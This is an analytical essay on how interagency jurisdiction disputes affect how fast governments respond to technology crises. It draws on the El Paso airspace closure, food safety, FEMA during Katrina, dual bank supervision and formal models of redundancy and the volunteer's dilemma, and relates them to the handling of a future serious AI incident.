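# Interagency turf disputes and the speed of response to technology crises, with what they predict for a serious AI incident

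## Shared jurisdiction and how to measure a delayed response

A turf dispute is a conflict between public bodies over who may, or who must, act on a problem. On 11 February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, then reopened it within hours. *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said the FAA closed the airspace because the Pentagon meant to test an anti-drone laser there before the two agencies had held a planned meeting about it.

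Turf disputes between agencies matter most when a technology is new and harm is spreading, because a recall, closure or order has to come from somebody with the legal power to issue it. Scholars and officials disagree about why responses are slow. Some blame the division of power among many agencies and would put one in charge. Others defend the division and blame poor coordination. A third group thinks agencies mostly lack legal powers and staff, however responsibilities are divided. The same disagreement now applies to serious AI incidents, in which an AI system's behaviour or misuse causes, or nearly causes, major harm and calls for government action within hours or days. Such an incident would fall to agencies whose statutes mostly predate AI.

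### Where an agency's power comes from

Jurisdiction is a public body's legal power to act on a given subject, place or person. In the United States it comes mainly from statutes, in which Congress creates an agency or gives a task to an existing one and sets out what the agency may do. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, gives the example of the Reclamation Act of 1902, which let the new Reclamation Service develop water resources for irrigation but gave it no authority over flood control. Agency lawyers interpret the statute first and may read it broadly. A court can reject their reading, and since 2024 American judges no longer defer to an agency merely because the wording is ambiguous.

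A president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use the powers they already hold, make them share information, or name a lead agency to direct the others' response. An order generally cannot create a power over private companies that neither a statute nor the Constitution supplies. A 2013 order, which *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014) lists among recent reorganisations, told agencies to coordinate their work against cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The head of a department can also delegate power to its bureaus. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Secretary of the Interior rearranged authority over offshore drilling by an order dated 19 May. Agencies can also divide the work between themselves in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that courts usually will not enforce.

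Legislators write most of these grants around the products, industries and dangers they know at the time. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) points out that giving a new responsibility to the agency that already does similar work often fails, because similarity is hard to judge in advance. In the 1930s policymakers could not tell whether food and drug advertising belonged with the Food and Drug Administration, which dealt with the products, or the Federal Trade Commission, which dealt with trade practices. The Social Security Administration must have looked like a natural home for disability insurance because it already paid pensions, but it ran the new programme badly.

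Some of the untidiness in agency jurisdiction is deliberate. In Ting's formal model, a legislature that cannot observe how hard an agency works must decide whether to give two tasks to one agency or to separate ones. The legislature does better with one agency when that agency wants to do less than the legislature does, because it can then tie a large reward to success on both tasks. When the agency cares more about one task than the legislature does, separate budgets stop it from moving money to that task. Freeman and Rossi's work on overlapping delegations, summarised in Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, also surveys theories in which Congress gains from redundant jurisdiction. Camacho and Glicksman (2021) report in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* that congressional staff have told researchers they sometimes draft statutes in contorted ways to protect a committee's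 control over an agency, so a boundary that looks like a drafting error in a crisis may be intentional.

### Overlap, gaps and four kinds of trouble

Overlap exists when two or more bodies hold power over the same problem. A gap exists when no body holds the power that the problem calls for. Camacho and Glicksman define overlap more narrowly, requiring that the bodies share both a subject and a function. By function they mean the kind of work, such as funding, research, distributing information, planning, setting standards, issuing permits, inspecting and enforcing. If one office sets rules for small businesses and another collects statistics on them, the two share a subject but do not overlap. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department do overlap because both enforce antitrust law, and critics have repeatedly proposed taking the job away from one of them.

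Looking at functions also shows that overlaps and gaps can coexist. Five agencies might all publish advice about a dangerous product, making the field look crowded to anyone counting agencies, although none of them can order the product off the market. Overlaps and gaps can also coexist across levels of government. A state may fill a federal gap unless it is blocked by preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state or local law on the same subject.

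The phrase "turf war" covers several situations with different causes and remedies. In the most familiar one, two agencies both claim the problem. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power and gas markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures trading, once fought in federal court over which of them had jurisdiction. That dispute prompted the Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction*. Rival agencies each have a reason to move first, so the problem may get plenty of attention. But companies face two sets of demands, and a court may later strike down a measure because the wrong agency took it.

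Two bodies may instead both deny responsibility for the problem, each reading its own statute narrowly and pointing to the other. From outside this looks like a gap in legal authority, but the power exists, and a president or cabinet secretary who oversees both could order one of them to use it.

In other cases, as with drug advertising in the 1930s, officials may be willing to act but nobody knows which agency is responsible. A legal opinion or a short statute can end that uncertainty, but would do little about an agency that knows the task is its own and does not want it.

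Two bodies can also act in conflict while each stays within its own powers, as happened over El Paso, where one controlled the flights and the other the laser. Neither was slow to act. A duty to consult each other first might have helped, but a ruling on which body controlled what would not have.

### Five dates

An analyst can judge whether a dispute delayed the response by using the same five dates for a contaminated food, a computer worm or a failing exchange.

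| Date | What fixes it | What usually fills the wait until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | A report of the danger reaches a public body | Weak evidence, disbelief, warnings scattered among offices |
| Recognition as a crisis | Officials who can commit staff treat the danger as urgent | Argument or doubt over who may, or must, act |
| Settlement of who acts | One body, or an agreed group, takes the job and the others stop contesting it or waiting | Missing powers, staff or evidence; legal procedure |
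| First protective action | An official step reduces harm: a recall, a closure, an order, a specific public warning | Poor compliance, measures that do not work |
| Control | The harm stops growing and officials begin to lift emergency measures | |

Strictly speaking, only the time between recognizing a crisis and settling which body is responsible for it counts as jurisdictional delay. Earlier delays occur before officials know they have a crisis to argue about, and later delays have other causes.

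The measure needs one adjustment, because agencies often act before anyone has settled the argument. If R is the date of recognition, S the date of settlement and A the date of the first protective action, then

jurisdictional delay = min(S, A) − R,

with zero as the floor. The clock stops at settlement or at the first protective action, whichever comes sooner. A quarrel that continues after the first recall may still spoil the response, but it did not hold up the recall. Where a plan has named a lead agency beforehand and the others accept it, S comes before R and the delay is zero.

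Suppose that a warning arrives on day 0 and officials recognise a crisis on day 40. On day 47 they agree on who will act, and on day 60 they issue a recall. Of the sixty days the public waited for protection, forty went to recognising the crisis, seven to settling jurisdiction and thirteen to obtaining whatever the responsible agency still lacked. The jurisdictional dispute would account for only about an eighth of the wait, even though a headline saying that agencies squabbled while people fell ill would be true.

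The argument itself delayed the recall by at most seven days. Laboratories may have been testing samples throughout, in which case an agreement on day 41 would not have brought the recall forward. But the measure also misses some delays that turf disputes cause. Divided responsibility can slow recognition of a problem. The National Transportation Safety Board said that the FAA and the Army had not shared safety data with each other about close calls around Reagan National Airport in Washington, where an airliner and an Army helicopter later collided, killing 67 people. An old dispute can also block a statute for years, so that an agency enters a crisis without a power it might otherwise have had. On the timeline, this delay appears after settlement as the result of a missing power, and the dispute that caused it is visible only in the longer history. Camacho and Glicksman treat the allocation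 of authority as one influence among several, alongside staff, money, politics and officials' respect for the law.

### Why accounts written afterwards exaggerate the dispute

Most of the evidence for these dates comes from later inquiries, hearings and journalism, which tend to make the dispute over jurisdiction look longer and more important than it was.

Hindsight is one reason writers date recognition too early. Once the outcome is known, an early warning that sat among hundreds of false alarms looks unmistakable. Each day that recognition is moved back adds a day to the apparent dispute. In the example above, an investigator who dated recognition to day 10 would count thirty-seven days of dispute instead of seven. Investigators can guard against this by dating recognition by what officials did at the time, such as calling an emergency meeting or reassigning staff, and ignoring what they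 later said they had suspected.

The people who supply the accounts also have an interest in what they say. An unclear boundary is a convenient explanation for officials under questioning because it lets them blame a structure instead of themselves. Agencies blame one another for the same reason, and their versions can diverge quickly. Within a day of the El Paso closure, an administration official told Semafor (*Confusion surrounds sudden El Paso airspace closure*, 2026) that cartel drones had breached American airspace, while two unnamed sources told the Texas Tribune (2026) that the FAA acted because the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use the laser.

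Case selection is the most serious problem, because studying each case more carefully cannot correct it. Crises that went well seldom lead to an inquiry. If two agencies settle competing claims in a phone call and issue a warning the same afternoon, the case will not appear in a book about turf wars. Reorganisations present the same problem because, as Camacho and Glicksman note, they often come in response to a crisis. Their recent examples include the aftermath of the 9/11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon explosion and the financial crash. Suppose that overlapping jurisdiction turns up in nine of every ten failures. If it also turns up in nine of every ten successes, it is a common condition of American government and predicts nothing. Hardly anyone has counted the successes, and Camacho and Glicksman say that useful empirical evidence on the tradeoffs between organisational designs is currently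 lacking. Documented failures can therefore show, step by step, how a dispute delayed a response, but not how often disputes do so.

A thorough inquiry does not guarantee the right remedy either. The 9/11 Commission traced the failure to stop the attacks partly to poor communication, information gaps and even hostility between intelligence agencies. Congress responded largely by centralising, creating a new Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Camacho and Glicksman see a mismatch, because the Commission had found a failure of coordination, whereas merging authority mainly brings economies of scale. They argue from logic and do not measure how the new office performed, but their argument is a good reason not to blame every failure involving several agencies on there being too many of them.

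### Why agencies defend some tasks and refuse others

Two agencies sometimes both disown a problem, which would not happen if officials always wanted more power. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989). He worked from close study of particular agencies. An earlier volume of his included case studies of agencies as different as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Maritime Commission, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012).

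Wilson thought that agencies are motivated more by autonomy than by the money, staff and responsibilities they are usually assumed to pursue, an assumption Ellison associates with Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). By autonomy Wilson meant undisputed jurisdiction, with "few or no bureaucratic rivals" and few political constraints from above. Growth can reduce an agency's autonomy because, as Ellison points out, each new responsibility brings more legislators and interest groups who expect a say.

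Agencies protect above all what Wilson called their critical task, the work their front-line staff do. That task changes very little even when everything around it does. After the environmental legislation of 1969, the Army Corps of Engineers adopted environmental goals, reorganised itself and opened its decisions to the public, but it went on developing water resources much as before, with some projects delayed or modified. Ellison derives from this the signs that an agency is guarding its autonomy: it avoids control by elected officials, resists encroachment by other agencies and avoids functions it does not want. The desire for autonomy therefore explains both why agencies fight over some tasks and why they refuse others.

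More surprisingly, agencies also refuse or neglect tasks that are close to their existing work and could enlarge their budgets. The Federal Bureau of Investigation resisted taking on narcotics cases, and the Navy and the Air Force long neglected the transport of troops and supplies. In a review of Wilson's book, the policy consultant who writes as davekasten adds that the Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget. According to the same review, the Social Security Administration could not refuse disability insurance, and staff who had taken pride in getting pensions out on time had to judge whether applicants were really disabled. Deadlines slipped, morale collapsed and conflict with Congress dragged on.

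As Ting summarizes Wilson, an agency may resist a new task because it could weaken the agency's sense of mission, cost more than it brings in, create new ways to fail, or attract rival agencies and more congressional committees. This suggests that in a crisis, officials will compete for a problem that resembles their critical task and that they can expect to solve, and will avoid one that is unfamiliar and likely to end badly. A new technology can easily present both kinds of problem, so that several agencies want to publish guidance on it but none wants to inspect it.

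Ting doubts that the reasons are firm enough to predict much. Whether a task fits an agency's mission is as hard to judge in advance as whether it resembles the agency's other work. The argument from cost does not explain why a legislature would decline to fund the task properly, and officials may instead fear losing the slack in their budgets. The fear of failure predicts little unless we know what happens to an agency that fails. Wilson himself doubted that a true organisation theory would ever exist, and his examples illustrate a tendency without showing how common it is. Ting's objection about failure matters most in an emergency. An agency head who expects worse treatment for a mistaken closure than for a late one has good reason to let somebody else go first, and that expectation depends on how Congress, the courts and the press have treated earlier mistakes.

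## The case for putting one agency in charge

When several agencies share responsibility, the head of each can wait for another to act first. Putting one agency in charge would remove that option. People who noticed a danger would know where to report it, the head of the agency could not blame another agency when Congress asked what had happened, and a superior could settle staff disputes without a court or the White House.

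### Why each agency waits

The law professor William Buzbee set out the theory behind this argument in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). In the tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture each have a reason to graze one more animal, and together they ruin it. Buzbee described the opposite risk: when many bodies share the opportunity to regulate a problem, it may be that none of them regulates it.

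Trouble begins when a problem does not fit within any one agency's legal powers. Urban sprawl, for example, comes from decisions about roads, taxes, sewers and zoning, so dozens of local, state and federal bodies can affect part of it and none can deal with the whole. People who want something done petition different offices, so each office receives a fraction of the complaints and underestimates the problem. If twenty complaints arrive a day and an office opens an inquiry once it has a hundred, a single agency would open one on day 5. Five agencies that received equal shares and did not pool them would each open one on day 25.

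Even officials who grasp the size of the problem have little incentive to act first. An agency that does so pays for the investigation, makes enemies among the firms it restricts and takes the blame if its measure fails. The benefits go to the public, and other agencies and legislators will claim some of the credit. If nobody acts, the blame is shared among all the agencies that could have. Each agency therefore does better by waiting to see whether another will act, and while they wait none of them builds up the staff or expertise to begin. Opponents of regulation can prolong the delay by telling each agency that the matter belongs to another. André's *Modern Disaster Fragmentation* quotes Buzbee's description of people who want action as "uncertain where to turn for regulatory relief", and applies his theory to federal disaster relief. That system involves thirty agencies and at least thirty-two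 congressional committees, and survivors must find and apply to programmes with different forms, conditions and deadlines.

Buzbee's theory fits slow problems best, because sprawl never reaches a day when failing to act becomes a scandal. An emergency on the evening news changes agencies' incentives, because the first to act can get much more credit, and it is easy to see who earned it. The theory therefore predicts long inaction before a crisis more confidently than paralysis during one. On the five-date timeline, most of the harm would then occur between the first warning and recognition, a period that the formula for jurisdictional delay leaves out.

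### When a rival keeps the problem

Once a problem is worth having, agencies may try to exclude each other. Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016), in *Turf Wars*, modelled this as a game between two agencies. One of them, the originator, starts with a task and can keep it, refer it to its partner or share it. Whoever holds the task then decides whether to work on it. An agency of productivity θ, a number between 0 and 1, produces an output x equal to θ if it works, at a cost k, and produces nothing if it does not. When both hold the task, agency 1 receives

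u₁ = m(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂)·(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − k (if it works)

The first term is what the agency gains from a good result, whoever produced it. The second is a prize that only one agency can win, such as a promotion or public credit. The size of the prize depends on β, and the final fraction is agency 1's chance of winning it. An agency that holds the task alone is certain to win the prize and receives (m + β)x₁ − k.

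Two of the model's results favour a single responsible body. First, an agency of middling productivity will work on a task of its own but not on a shared one, because a partner might take the prize. This matches the waiting that Buzbee describes. Second, the model produces turf wars, in which the originator keeps a task that the two agencies would have done better together. Suppose the originator's productivity is 0.75, the partner's is 0.95, the cost is 0.58, and the total reward, 2m + β, is fixed at 1. When the prize, β, is 0.80, sharing is worth 0.134 to the originator and keeping is worth 0.095, so it shares. When β is 0.95, sharing is worth 0.109 and keeping is worth 0.151, so it keeps the task, and joint output falls from 1.70 to 0.75.

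Herrera and colleagues tested these values with 192 people at Columbia University, whom they paired at random for sixty rounds and paid according to the results. Originators of productivity 0.75 kept the task in 84% of rounds when the prize was largest and in at most 8% when it was smaller. Originators who were much weaker than their partners, or exactly as strong, kept it in at most 9% of rounds, whatever the size of the prize. Pairs for whom the model predicted a turf war earned 31% of the maximum joint payoff, compared with 89% for pairs for whom it predicted collaboration.

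However, raising a small prize made people work harder, and competition caused losses only when the prize outweighed everything else. The experiment is evidence that rivalry makes a response worse, but it did not measure delay, because an originator who kept the task went ahead with it. Rivalry would cause delay if the excluded agency held something the originator needed, such as laboratory results or a field report.

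Herrera and colleagues mention withholding information as a tactic but do not model it. Tai models it in *Interagency Information Sharing with Resource Competition*. In the model, a political superior divides support between two agencies according to their abilities, watches what they produce and then divides it again. Each agency wants the other's information but also wants to look more capable than the other. Cooperation is relatively easy in the last round, when there is no further allocation to win, and harder before it. Cooperation is therefore harder for agencies that expect to compete again over the next budget.

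### What divided regulation costs firms

The best statistical evidence against divided jurisdiction concerns companies. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used the Federal Register, the daily journal in which American agencies publish proposed rules, final rules and notices. They took its full text from 1994 to 2019 and had a program sort it into 100 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. For each topic and year they calculated

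fragmentation = 1 − Σ s²

where s is one agency's share of the words written on that topic, and the sum runs over all agencies. If one agency wrote everything, the score is 0. If the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote 5% and the Federal Reserve 95%, it is 0.095. Nuclear materials and aviation safety inspection scored between 0.34 and 0.38, among the lowest, and freedom of information scored about 0.95. Kalmenovitz and colleagues then weighted the topics by the space each one took up in a company's annual report, which gave every company a score for every year, 60,573 in all.

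Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared companies with themselves over time and with others in the same industry and year. In the 2022 draft of their paper, when a company's fragmentation score rose by one standard deviation, its overhead costs rose the next year by 3.8% of a standard deviation and its productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation. About 0.67 fewer new companies went public in its industry. The published article adds that small firms became more likely to leave. These effects are modest but all unfavorable. They were weaker where agencies had written their documents jointly, so contradictory demands seem to cost companies more than duplicated ones.

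None of this measures how quickly agencies respond to a crisis. The figures describe the burden on companies in ordinary times, and a company may spend heavily to satisfy four regulators that would all act within hours of an emergency. Average fragmentation also rose by almost seven percentage points between 2008 and 2010, during the financial crisis, and then fell back. If a crisis draws agencies in, finding many of them involved doesn't show that their number caused the problems.

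Companies with more fragmented regulators spent less on lobbying, probably because they could not tell where to aim it. This supports Buzbee's claim that scattered responsibility discourages petitioners, although he expected companies that oppose regulation to benefit from the confusion. *Regulatory Fragmentation*, a plain summary of the same research, also reports that regulators were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into subjects outside its core expertise. Ambitious staff may therefore welcome the unfamiliar work that Wilson thought agencies shun, at least when it consists of writing rules and carries little risk of public failure.

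### The single food agency

Food safety is the usual example in arguments for a single agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts at least 30 federal laws on food safety and quality, administered by 15 agencies. The Food and Drug Administration regulates cheese pizza, for example, while the Food Safety and Inspection Service, a branch of the Agriculture Department, regulates pepperoni pizza. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), this division causes inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and waste. GAO has listed food safety as high-risk since 2007.

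Attempts to merge food safety functions into one agency have failed since 1949, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Proposes to Consolidate Food Safety Authority into One Agency*. Senator Richard Durbin and Representative Rosa DeLauro introduced a bill for a single independent agency in 2015, after similar bills in 1999, 2004, 2005 and 2007 (Nestle, *A single food agency?*, 2015). Support has come from both parties. In 2017 President Trump ordered a review of the executive branch that led to a proposal to merge the food work of the two main regulators, with thousands of staff and a joint budget of about $2.8 billion. Food Safety News' *A future looking prevention based national food safety strategy* (2025) lists the National Academies of Sciences among the supporters of a single agency.

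Congress has passed none of these plans, and the auditors have scaled back their request. In 2011 they were still calling for a single agency, according to Food Politics' *Way to go GAO! A single food safety agency* (2011). By 2017 they were asking the White House for a national strategy with sustained high-level leadership. The Agriculture Department disagreed that the country needed a strategy, and in January 2025 officials had no plans to write one.

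Experience abroad is more encouraging. GAO testified in 2005 that Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had also had fragmented food safety systems before each put a single agency in the lead. Officials there told the auditors that responsibilities had become clearer and enforcement more consistent or more timely, and that the benefits had exceeded the costs or would do so. But the officials were judging their own reforms, and none of the seven governments had analysed the results.

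### What a merger costs

Congress tried consolidation on a far larger scale after the attacks of 11 September. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 combined twenty-two agencies and offices, with some 180,000 employees, into a new Department of Homeland Security. They included the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had been independent since 1979 and whose director had sat in President Clinton's cabinet. FEMA's director now answered to a secretary whose first concern was terrorism. The department ran its terrorism preparedness grants from another office, and in July 2005 the secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that FEMA would lose its remaining preparedness work.

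Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Forecasters had warned of it for days, and President Bush had declared an emergency in Louisiana on 27 August. A national plan adopted the previous December had already made the secretary of homeland security, Michael Chertoff, responsible for coordinating the federal response. The plan had therefore settled who was in charge before anyone recognized the crisis, so the jurisdictional delay under the formula was zero. People in New Orleans nevertheless waited days for food, water and buses. Chertoff did not declare an "incident of national significance", a formal step under the plan, until 30 August, the day after landfall.

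Michael Brown, who led FEMA at the time, told Congress that the department had drained his agency of money and staff. He had every reason to blame the structure, but FEMA did lose its preparedness work, and Congress restored it in 2006. Supporters of the merger point out that FEMA also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and that it improved later in the decade under a more experienced director. They also note that Congress left FEMA inside the department in 2006 and protected it by law from further cuts to its functions and resources. They conclude that the merger was sound but that Congress had failed to protect a small mission from a dominant one.

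Even a sound merger of agencies takes years to settle. GAO put the creation of the Department of Homeland Security on its high-risk list in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list two decades later. A country that merges its agencies shortly before a crisis goes through the disruption of reorganising just when it most needs to respond quickly.

A merger does not necessarily end the rivalry either. Herrera and colleagues note that competition may be fiercer inside an organisation than between organisations, and cite the feud between the operations and analysis branches of the Central Intelligence Agency. They also retell Wilson's account of rivalry under a single head at the Drug Enforcement Administration, which divided money for buying evidence among its regions according to their past arrests. As many as six regions might have an interest in one heroin network,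 and each had a reason to keep its informants to itself. When the agency set up joint task forces, regional offices were reluctant to lend them their best agents.

A merged agency may also acquire conflicting goals. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) compared a broad set of federal agencies and found that regulators that also had other jobs met their goals less well. His main case was the Minerals Management Service, which collected oil revenue, promoted drilling and regulated offshore safety. The Interior Department split it into three after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But Carrigan also found that keeping such jobs together can work better than dividing them, because the tasks still need close coordination even when their goals conflict.

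Those who favour merger can accept Carrigan's finding and answer that agencies should be combined by purpose. In 2010 Congress moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and several other banking regulators to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had no other job. A food safety agency outside the Agriculture Department would likewise separate inspection from the promotion of American farm products. This argument is strongest for subjects with clear boundaries, which food more or less has. A technology used in banks, hospitals and power stations has no such boundaries, so the single agency that some propose for AI would share jurisdiction with the regulators of all three from the start.

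## The case for keeping several agencies and coordinating them

If the only agency with power over a danger misjudges it, or has too few staff to investigate, no other agency can step in. Defenders of divided responsibility therefore see overlap as insurance. They would deal with its drawbacks by coordinating the agencies instead of merging them.

### Overlap as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlapping agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a flight he had taken on which the rudder malfunctioned, but the pilot landed safely by compensating with other parts of the aircraft. Engineers build in such spare capacity on purpose, while government reformers usually treat it as waste. Landau also thought that duplication exposes mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's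 attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". If only one agency inspects a product, it also provides the only account of how good the inspections are.

Jonathan Bendor developed the argument formally in *Parallel Systems* (1985). Its core is a multiplication. If each of n agencies fails to act on a danger with probability f, and one agency's failure makes another's no more likely, then

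P(all fail) = fⁿ

If f = 0.3, the probability that the public goes unprotected is 0.3 with one agency, 0.09 with two and 0.027 with three. Three such agencies together are then more dependable than a single agency that fails one time in twenty. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) illustrates the point with offshore drilling. If the bureau responsible for drilling safety neglected its standards, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find the fault.

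The multiplication depends heavily on the failures being independent. Agencies answer to the same president, and many use the same data and stop work in the same government shutdown. Suppose a shared cause disables every agency at once with probability 0.1, and separate causes raise each agency's total probability of failure to 0.3. Three agencies then all fail with probability 0.11, about four times the earlier figure, and adding more agencies cannot bring it below 0.1.

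Overlap also makes mistaken action more likely. If each agency would wrongly order a closure 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of three does so is 14%. Overlap is therefore worth having when acting late does far more harm than acting needlessly.

### Why extra agencies may wait for each other

Officials know that other agencies exist and may adjust their own effort, whereas a spare part works or fails whatever the other parts do. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier theorists had taken agencies' behaviour as given. In his model, a political superior decides how many agencies will handle a task, and each agency then chooses how hard to work. Extra agencies can help a superior whose aims differ from theirs. But when one agency wants roughly what the superior wants, adding others can reduce what gets done, because each leaves the work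 to the rest.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) describes the simplest game with this structure. The game quantifies the waiting in Buzbee's regulatory commons. Each of n agencies gains b if at least one of them acts, and each agency that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time, without consulting one another. A sole agency always acts, because it gains b − c by acting and nothing by waiting. When there are several, each would prefer another agency to act.

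Let q be the probability that an agency holds back. If it acts, it receives b − c for certain. If it holds back, it receives b unless all the other n − 1 agencies hold back too, so it expects b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Certainty either way would be unstable. If the others were sure to act, an agency would do better to hold back, and if they were sure not to, it would do better to act. When all the agencies behave alike, they must therefore be indifferent between the two choices:

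b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Diekmann (1993) states the result in this form. Since all n agencies must hold back for nothing to happen,

P(nobody acts) = qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of acting is 30% of the benefit to each agency, the chance that nobody acts is 9% with two agencies, 16% with three and 22% with five. The chance rises because each agency holds back more often when there are more of them, 30% of the time with two, 55% with three and 74% with five. Experiments only partly support this. Individuals do volunteer less often in larger groups, but the chance that nobody volunteers has not reliably risen with group size.

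Real agencies both break down and wait, and the two models can be combined. Let an agency's attempt fail with probability f, and let the agency pay c whether or not it succeeds. Trying is then worth b(1 − f) times the chance that every other agency achieves nothing. Setting that equal to c, as before, gives

P(nobody succeeds) = (c / b(1 − f))^(n/(n−1))

This holds as long as agencies have some reason to wait. If the burden of acting is small enough, all of them try and the probability is fⁿ. The table gives the probability that the public goes unprotected when f and c/b are both 0.3.

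| Number of agencies | Agencies only break down | Agencies only wait | Agencies do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

On these figures, adding a second agency helps a lot, adding a third undoes most of the gain, and five agencies do worse than one. But if a lower cost of acting first brings c/b down to 0.1, the combined probability is 0.05 with three agencies and 0.09 with five, compared with 0.30 with one. The biological study *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* suggests a related remedy, which is to increase the damage everybody suffers if nobody acts.

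Landau's multiplication best describes routine work, such as scheduled inspections or disease surveillance, that each agency does regardless of what the others are doing and with its own staff, data and money. The volunteer's dilemma better describes a single costly decision, such as closing a factory or suing a large company, where action by one agency would be enough and none can see what the others are preparing. Overlap is therefore more useful for noticing a danger than for deciding who will issue the order.

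Agencies can escape the dilemma by agreeing in advance who will volunteer. The game also has stable outcomes in which exactly one player always acts, but as Diekmann notes, players usually cannot reach them without coordination. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, show that when players settle into such an outcome by habit, the volunteer need not be the one who can act most easily. That is a reason to choose a lead agency deliberately, as the American plan for cyber incidents does. Adding a designated backup could protect against the lead's failure without leaving agencies waiting for each other to act. If each fails 30% of the time, independently, and the backup always steps in when the lead fails, the public goes unprotected 9% of the time. But the backup has to know that the lead has failed, so the plan needs a deadline after which the backup takes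 over.

### Two supervisors for one bank

American banking provides unusually good evidence of what overlapping agencies do in practice. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Both apply the same rules. Their examiners visit the bank, review its loans and rate its condition from 1, the best, to 5. The rating, known as CAMELS after its six components, affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

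Comparing banks under different supervisors would prove little, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank might seek out a lenient supervisor. The Riegle Act, which Congress passed in 1994 to reduce paperwork, removed much of this difficulty. After it passed, state and federal examiners began to take turns examining the same bank, every twelve months for larger banks and every eighteen for smaller ones, on a schedule that did not depend on the bank's health. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) treats this rotation as a natural experiment and studies ratings from 1996 to 2010. The rotation covered only banks whose latest rating was 1 or 2, so the results concern banks that seemed sound.

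Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners upgraded more often, which undid some of the downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a sign that the banks were correcting problems. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments had less money and fewer skilled staff. The data did not support the suspicion that examiners were lenient toward banks that might later hire them.

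Lenient states, where the gap between state and federal ratings was wider, also had more bank failures. More of their banks were unable to repay the federal aid they had received in the financial crisis, and the FDIC recovered less on the assets of those that failed. Individual banks with a wider gap between their ratings were also more likely to fail. But the rotation supports the finding about ratings more firmly than the link to failures. A local slump can make state examiners gentler and also cause banks to fail, so it may explain part of the link. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* stated as a finding that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but the abstract of the version published under the same title in 2014 states only that it "may" do so.

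The state supervisors' professional association sent the four economists formal comments on an early draft (CSBS 2012). Two of the four worked at regional Federal Reserve banks at the time, and the Federal Reserve is one of the supervisors they compared. This is a reason for caution, although the fixed schedule limits how much the economists' choices could have affected the result.

Both supporters and opponents of merging agencies can cite the study. A bank with only a state supervisor would have faced only the more lenient examiners, so the federal supervisor did provide insurance against lax supervision. Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors had overseen banks at the same time, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was significantly more lenient once they took turns. The duplication that Congress removed had therefore been useful. But a single federal supervisor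 would have been strict at every visit, with no state examiner to reverse its downgrades.

Disagreement between supervisors can also delay action. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that attributed the failure largely to late corrective action, and the lateness to inconsistent oversight by the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC. Supervisors may agree on who has jurisdiction and still disagree about a bank's condition. On the five-date timeline, this disagreement delays recognition, so the formula for jurisdictional delay does not include it.

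### Ways of coordinating, and their speed

Even an ambitious merger would leave many agencies sharing work. According to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, the average law gives tasks to almost three executive agencies. Biber (2012), in a reply to Freeman and Rossi, describes the choice between combining decisions and dividing them as a permanent problem of government. Freeman and Rossi conclude that coordination is often better than merger, because it can reduce contradiction while letting agencies keep their separate expertise and check one another. They sort the tools for coordination into consultation, agreements, joint policymaking and direction by the White House.

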